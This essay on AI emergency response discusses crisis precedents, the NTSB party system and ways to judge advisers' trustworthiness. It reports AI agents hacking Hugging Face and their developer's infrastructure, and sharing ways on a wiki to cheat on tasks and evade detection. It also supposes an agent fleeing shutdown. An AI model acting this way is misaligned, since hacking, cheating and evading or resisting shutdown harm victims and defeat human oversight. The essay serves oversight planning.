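| Kakao | The fire was obvious at once | Just over five days |
| Deepwater Horizon | More than three months for the final estimate of the flow | 87 days to stop the leak |
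| Fukushima | Two months for TEPCO to admit the meltdowns | Nine months to declare the reactors stable |

A quick diagnosis did not always bring a quick recovery, and BP capped its well before the government had settled how much oil was escaping. Responders can do a lot without a full explanation. Colonial's employees stopped the pipeline before they knew how far the attackers had got, and an AI developer can likewise pause an agent before knowing why it misbehaved. The lesson that probably carries over best is that the engineers on duty should have the authority to do this.

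AI developers would find it much harder to copy how companies restarted after these emergencies. Colonial could check that its control systems were clean, and CrowdStrike could test a corrected file. A developer that does not understand why its model failed cannot honestly say that it has fixed the cause. Officials and the developer would need to agree on what the model must do, and for how long, before restoring each of its abilities. The Deepwater Horizon pressure limits are a useful example. Officials and BP wrote them down before they saw the result, so when the reading fell between the limits, they had a specific question for an expert. An AI agent could return first to a small group of customers, much as CrowdStrike now releases its updates, and without access to the internet or to payments.

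Hsieh's overnight work on the BP well would be difficult to repeat for AI. BP's engineers and the government's scientists lacked measurements, but they had well-tested equations for how oil moves through rock. An AI developer may have complete logs of what an agent did but no good theory of why. Nuclear engineers could not rebuild a damaged reactor and run the accident again, but AI experts can rerun a failure if the developer has kept the version that failed. They can run a copy of it thousands of times in isolation, changing one condition at a time to see when the behaviour stops. Even if these tests don't explain the failure, responders can use them to learn which situations to avoid.

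The dispute over the oil flow applies almost directly to an AI emergency. Ministers will want to know how many agents are involved, how many systems they have entered and whether any copies remain. The developer will have the best figures, but may face fines or lawsuits that depend on them. Officials should therefore ask for the raw records along with the company's total. They should also collect evidence that does not pass through the company, such as reports from victims and network records from cloud providers, which would be the equivalent of the underwater video. A large gap between the company's total and the outside evidence would be a reason to send in investigators, though the cause might well be an honest mistake.

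Putting officials and engineers in the same room is also more useful when nobody understands the problem. Kan's visit to TEPCO's headquarters worked partly because officials could hear engineers disagree and admit what they did not know, which a spokesperson on the telephone tends to leave out. Officials who hear that uncertainty directly may be less likely to give an order that makes no technical sense, whatever their legal powers.

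Ministers should be more careful about copying O'Neil's early announcement. She could safely tell the public on the first morning that there had been no attack, because CrowdStrike had found its own error and had a working repair. With an AI agent, it may take days to establish whether it malfunctioned or followed a hidden instruction from a criminal. A minister would be safer describing the harm, telling people what to do and saying that the cause is still unknown. This has long been the practice after air crashes, and it helps that the investigators' job is separate from assigning blame.

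Some AI emergencies would have no real precedent among the five cases. Unlike leaking oil, an agent trying to keep running might notice that its accounts are being closed and move elsewhere. Responders would then need to act on many machines at once and avoid discussing the plan on systems the agent can read. The banking and cyber cases are better guides to this than a burst well, because they involved people who could react. AI is easier to deal with in one way, because an agent does nothing more once every computer running it is off, whereas a reactor produces dangerous heat long after it stops.

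In both the Korean fires and Fukushima, something people needed for the response was inside the thing that failed. This could easily happen again with AI. The invoicing firm in the invented emergency made this mistake with its stop command. A developer could make it if its engineers need the faulty model to read the logs, and a crisis centre could make it by relying on an AI assistant from the company whose model is causing the emergency. Drills can find these dependencies if the organisers actually switch the service off.

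Colonial ran small parts of its pipeline by hand during the shutdown. Blount told the Senate this was possible because a few employees remembered how the company had worked before computers, and that most of that generation had retired or soon would. Any business that hands work to AI agents will face the same problem after some years. A government that wants to be able to order those agents shut down will need to know which hospitals, banks and power companies still employ people who can do the work themselves.

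## Can companies and experts be trusted as advisers?

Company engineers who advise officials in a crisis have a conflict of interest. Victims may sue the developer that best understands a failing model, and anything its staff tell a minister could support the claim. Its rivals may also be in the meeting, and if ministers are choosing between suspending one company's agents and suspending everybody's, each developer has a commercial reason to prefer one option.

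A company's interests can make its advice hard to judge. By the government's account, the jailbreak report behind the June order against Anthropic came from Amazon, which was an investor in Anthropic but also makes its own AI models. An official could have believed the warning because it would cost Amazon money, or doubted it because it would hurt one of Amazon's competitors.

AI companies are also preparing their political defence. NDTV, summarising an October 2026 report by the news site Axios, said that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms were privately discussing how the public and politicians would react to a disaster, such as a cyberattack that cut off electricity or banking. The executives expected no new regulation before such a disaster but wanted to influence the laws that came after it. OpenAI said its exercises were a way to prepare and did not treat any scenario as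 inevitable. Most large companies plan for bad publicity, but an AI company may be explaining a fault to ministers while also drafting its position on the law that will follow.

Officials who exclude the company will not have the facts. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. In the invented payments emergency, the Sydney agents stopped only after the developer joined the call. But the company may not have the facts either. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agent had attacked Hugging Face, and the two companies first discussed it on or around 20 July, according to Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. By then Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and the FBI knew about it. Officials therefore need both the company and someone who can check what it tells them.

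### How air accident investigators use manufacturers

Other fields also have to deal with conflicts of interest, and they use rules to do it. American drug regulators make the outside experts on their advisory committees disclose financial interests. They can exclude experts who have a conflict, or admit them if nobody else has the knowledge. Air crash investigations have the most complete rules.

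The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States, has about 400 employees for some 2,000 accidents and incidents a year, according to its *The Party System*. It cannot employ a specialist in every engine, so it borrows specialists from the companies involved, which it calls "parties". Company staff sign a form, the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which comes with guidance explaining each step.

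The lead investigator first decides whom to invite. The aviation regulator joins automatically, but no other organisation has a right to take part. A company can join only if it has technical knowledge that the investigators need, and it can send only people with that knowledge. Lawyers, insurers and anyone representing claimants may not take part, and executives without relevant technical expertise are generally excluded too.

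Each company then names a coordinator, who must be available at all times while investigators are at the crash site and senior enough to answer requests without needing much approval. All participants promise not to withhold relevant information. They also accept that their company cannot later claim legal privilege in a lawsuit for information it received through the investigation.

The investigators divide the work among groups, each under an NTSB chair, and company specialists examine the evidence alongside them. All members of a group sign its shared notes before they leave, and anyone who still disagrees writes the objection next to their signature. The coordinators meet the investigators at the end of each working day. A manufacturer that wants to warn other airlines about a fault shows the lead investigator a draft and sends the warning once the investigator agrees.

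The companies' direct role ends once they have checked the factual reports for accuracy, and NTSB staff do the analysis alone. A company can submit its own view of the cause, which goes into the public file. The board then settles the final report at a public meeting where the companies may not speak.

Until the board adopts that report, companies may not tell the public what they think happened, and the NTSB enforces this rule. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California after the company published its own speculation about the cause, according to the NTSB (2018) letter to Elon Musk. Tesla remained a party to two other investigations. After a Boeing executive discussed the 2024 door-plug blowout with reporters, the NTSB announced in *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) that the company would stay in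 the investigation but lose access to the information the investigation produced. Boeing could not question other participants at the hearing, and the NTSB said it would use subpoenas to get what it needed.

### Whether the party system works

According to Salon (1999), defenders say the conflicts of interest balance out because every party has one, while critics say the NTSB relies too heavily on potential defendants for information. The NTSB's chairman at the time asked the research organisation RAND to look into it. RAND's report, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), concluded that the system worked well in most circumstances despite its inherent conflicts. It also raised concerns that a lack of training, equipment and facilities was weakening the NTSB's ability to lead investigations. Investigators need to understand a manufacturer's explanation to supervise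 the manufacturer properly.

The defenders' argument applies only partly to AI. After a crash, the airline, the aircraft maker and the engine maker often have reasons to blame each other, so each has an incentive to expose what the others leave out. An AI incident may involve only one developer and one victim who doesn't understand what happened. Officials could recreate some of this mutual checking by also inviting the cloud provider and the business that deployed the agent.

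Aviation also shows that a company's engineers can supply useful facts and still be poor judges when the company has a stake in the outcome. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the American regulator had let Boeing's own staff do much of the safety certification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes how managers who put Boeing's timetable first often overruled technical experts. A 2020 law limited self-certification and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

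### Which rules would work during a crisis

Most of the party system's conduct rules could apply from the first hour. Officials could ask a developer to send an engineer instead of a lawyer, to name a coordinator who can answer without approval, and to promise to withhold nothing. The daily meeting could become hourly. The signed notes would take a few minutes if they were a short list of agreed facts with any objections beside them. With such a list, senior officials might have learned much sooner that outside experts rejected the official flow estimate in the Deepwater Horizon spill. The ban on discussing causes in public would also work, provided the company could still warn customers after officials had seen the warnings.

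The rule that keeps companies out of the analysis would not work unchanged in an AI emergency. NTSB staff analyse a crash over a year or more, when the emergency response no longer depends on their findings. In an AI emergency, officials need a diagnosis to decide what to switch off, and the developer may be the only one able to make it. Officials could treat the developer's diagnosis as a working assumption and ask someone independent to try to disprove it. The developer could also explain what each containment option would do and then leave before ministers choose, particularly if one option would suspend a rival's product.

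Restricting what advisers can tell their colleagues would be harmful, because those colleagues have to repair the system. Expelling a company makes no sense when it is the only one that can stop the agents. Boeing's punishment is a better model, but it depends on the NTSB's power to demand records, which Australia's National Coordination Mechanism does not have.

Confidentiality between competitors needs more care. The regulation, as reproduced on FindLaw, allows the NTSB to share one party's confidential information with the other parties during an investigation. If officials shared a developer's training methods with its rivals in this way, the developer might tell them much less next time. They could instead question rivals separately and share with each only what it needs in order to act.

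The international convention on civil aviation also has a useful rule for foreign companies. The country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation, and the country that made the aircraft sends an accredited representative, who can bring the manufacturer's staff as advisers. An Australian inquiry into an American AI agent could work the same way, with the American testing centre as the representative and the developer's engineers as its advisers.

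### What happened when OpenAI invited the investigators

In the AI industry's most thorough outside investigation so far, the company chose the investigators and set the terms, which is almost the reverse of the party system. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let three researchers into its San Francisco offices, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit. According to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, the researchers could study the logs only on the premises and mostly had to keep to a single week of the agents' activity. OpenAI first gave them two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, said they did not learn how the agents organised themselves until the last day.

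In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR took no payment for the work, according to its *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, an Argentine reprint of the report's summary. It did receive free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000, as a reader noted in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a copy on the forum LessWrong. Another commenter called for "NTSB-level access". The investigation did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought was probably more important for judging the incident's seriousness.

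The researchers had more than 1,000 very long transcripts, so they used AI, mostly OpenAI's own models, to analyse them. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found this analysis "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. An independent expert may therefore depend on the company for tools as well as evidence, so officials should have models from another developer ready for this work.

OpenAI said the collaboration set an important precedent. It revealed a great deal, and OpenAI supported publishing the findings. But the researchers noted that their work depended on "strong working relationships with companies", which would make anyone hesitate to write something that might end those relationships. Even before OpenAI gave it access, METR had called for independent researchers to investigate serious incidents, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root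 cause investigations* reported.

### Who else could advise

An AI safety institute is the obvious adviser, but its weak point is that its own government can interfere with its work. One example is the American testing centre at NIST, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In April the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order. They had already made it take down the announcement of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

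In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to move three senior staff from the US AI testing centre to the White House, where they would report to two of the president's advisers. An unnamed White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which houses the centre. In November two former officials said the White House had asked staff to report to one of its offices informally, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The centre still had no permanent head, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics worried that officials might alter or tone down its findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

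Both sides have a point, and they are mostly talking about different jobs. In an emergency, an institute that can reach the president's staff in five minutes is better than one that has to go through a department. But the same closeness makes the institute less believable when the public wants to know whether a model is safe to switch back on. The informality is the worst part, because nobody outside can see who changed a finding or why. Giving the institute a formal line to the crisis team and the right to publish its assessments afterwards would bring most of the benefit with less damage to its credibility.

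The companies' attitude is harder to interpret. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre and give it more resources, which could mean that it values competent testing, or that it prefers a small civilian office it knows well to security agencies that might delay its releases.

Information Age reported that Australia has put its institute in the industry department, separate from the planned regulator. The separation should help developers speak freely to the institute's testers, though the department also has an interest in attracting AI investment.

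Academics have fewer ties to ministers but much less access. Many also rely on companies for research money or free computing. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told AP there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work at OpenAI, argues that secrecy is a poor reason to restrict access, since outside experts can already examine nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also guard their designs.

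Outside security researchers need no permission to study the traces that AI agents leave in public. In late August 2026 Sydney Von Arx, who runs the non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a German wiki for programmers. The agents had turned it into a message board for sharing ways to cheat on tasks and avoid detection. Many used names that suggested a link to OpenAI. Reuters' *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected* reported that the company had known about the episode for weeks. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reported that six independent investigators then found ten more sites that OpenAI's agents had used. OpenAI compared the activity to spam.

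These researchers are independent of the companies, but they were not fast. The agents had started using the wiki in May, and its moderator had been deleting their pages since June, presumably without knowing whom to tell. The researchers could also see only public information, so they could show that something had happened but not why.

Employees know the most and have the most to lose by speaking up. Four people familiar with OpenAI's investigation told Reuters that some investigators had wanted a broader inquiry but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Without a protected channel to an official, an employee in that position can keep quiet, talk to a reporter or resign. Resigning can affect policy, and AP noted that President Trump changed several AI policies after an Anthropic engineer left with a public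 warning. But resigning is no use when an agent has to be stopped the same night.

Somani and colleagues recommend disclosure channels and safeguards for developers' staff. California already requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, and the European Commission's AI Office takes confidential tips directly. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) favours anonymous, no-fault reporting like the scheme used in aviation. Such schemes are good at revealing patterns over months, but for an emergency the channel also needs someone on duty who can tell a real warning from a hoax. An official could check a tip without revealing it by asking the company a precise question, such as whether a particular training run is still going.

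| Source | Access to models | Speed | Security clearance | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute | Tests by agreement, sometimes before release; sees logs if the company provides them | Hours, if it keeps staff on call | Staff can get it in advance | Companies for access; politicians for money, leadership and permission to publish |
| Academics | Public and downloadable models | Days or weeks, unless a government has retained them | Few have it | Often companies, for funding or computing |
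| Outside security researchers | Only the traces that agents leave in public | Months in the German case | Seldom have it, but do not need it to study public evidence | Donors or their own savings |
| Employees | Whatever their job lets them see | Minutes, if someone answers | Not needed to give a warning | The company, for pay, shares and career |

The differences in access can change the diagnosis. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a financial advice firm's AI assistant causes an incident, and the firm, the model's developer and a regulator each investigate. The developer can look inside the model, the firm can see how it set up the assistant, and the regulator can see only the assistant's behaviour from outside. They may honestly disagree, so officials should ask what an adviser has been able to examine before they suspect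 a cover-up.

### Ways to organise the advice

A standing panel would gather security-cleared experts in advance and publish their interests. Britain has a similar body, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, whose membership varies with the crisis. During COVID-19 the government at first kept the members' names secret, and critics objected when they learned that the prime minister's chief adviser had attended meetings. A panel offers a range of opinion and can continue if it loses any one member. But its members have other jobs, and a group that meets twice a year will be slow to respond to a crisis late in the evening.

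Secondments place company engineers in government temporarily. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already borrows specialists part-time from industry through a scheme called Industry 100. Secondees know which records to ask for and can tell when an answer is evasive. They will probably return to their employer, so they should not advise on its incidents, even though those are the ones they know most about. The dismissal at the American centre suggests that even former employees can attract political suspicion.

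Making the institute the lead technical adviser gives ministers one team that practises together. Wilkinson and colleagues want institutes to have formal, funded crisis-response mandates as well as a role in monitoring risk. But one political appointment could then compromise the government's main source of advice. The institute should also not run the inquiry afterwards, because it would be judging its own decisions. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that aviation depends on separating operators, regulators and investigators, because otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them.

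The best of these arrangements for the first night of a crisis seems to be for an institute to lead, with a small panel on call to challenge it. Secondees would help train the institute's staff in quieter months. A separate investigator would take over once the danger had passed, though being separate would not guarantee its independence. For example, President Trump removed the NTSB's vice-chair in May 2025, before the vice-chair's term ended.

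### How to measure trust

Officials can judge much of an adviser's trustworthiness from its record. The simplest measure is response time. An official could ring each company's coordinator at random hours and note how long it takes to reach someone who can answer a technical question, and then someone who can stop an AI agent.

Exercises can test whether a company is candid. The organisers could give the company's team an awkward fact, such as a log showing that a second product has the same fault, and record whether the team volunteers it, admits it when asked or withholds it. People behave better when they know they are being watched, so a good result would prove little, but a bad one would be alarming. The organisers could also give the same evidence to the developer, the institute and the panel separately and compare their diagnoses.

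Real incidents provide better evidence. For each one, officials could compare the company's first account with the final findings and record who discovered any difference. According to ITPro, both OpenAI and Anthropic had to add to their first reports in the summer of 2026. Anthropic found its missing case itself, whereas outsiders exposed the German wiki. A company that corrects its account before anyone else notices the error deserves more trust than one that does so only after a journalist asks, even if both made the same mistake.

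An institute should be judged partly by how often it publishes findings that its own government or a large developer would dislike. The American centre has stopped publishing, so outsiders cannot currently judge it this way. If assessments had to be published after a fixed delay unless a named official blocked them in writing, outsiders would at least know who had intervened.

The companies that signed the White House accord have undertaken to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent committee that will assess their compliance is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Each company picks its own auditor, so it can replace one it does not like. It can also limit what the auditor sees. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a separate fund to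 select, assign and pay the evaluators, so that they do not owe their jobs to the company under review. Until something like that exists, the most informative things to know about an audit may be whether the auditor reported anything the company would have preferred to leave out, and whether the company hired the same auditor again.
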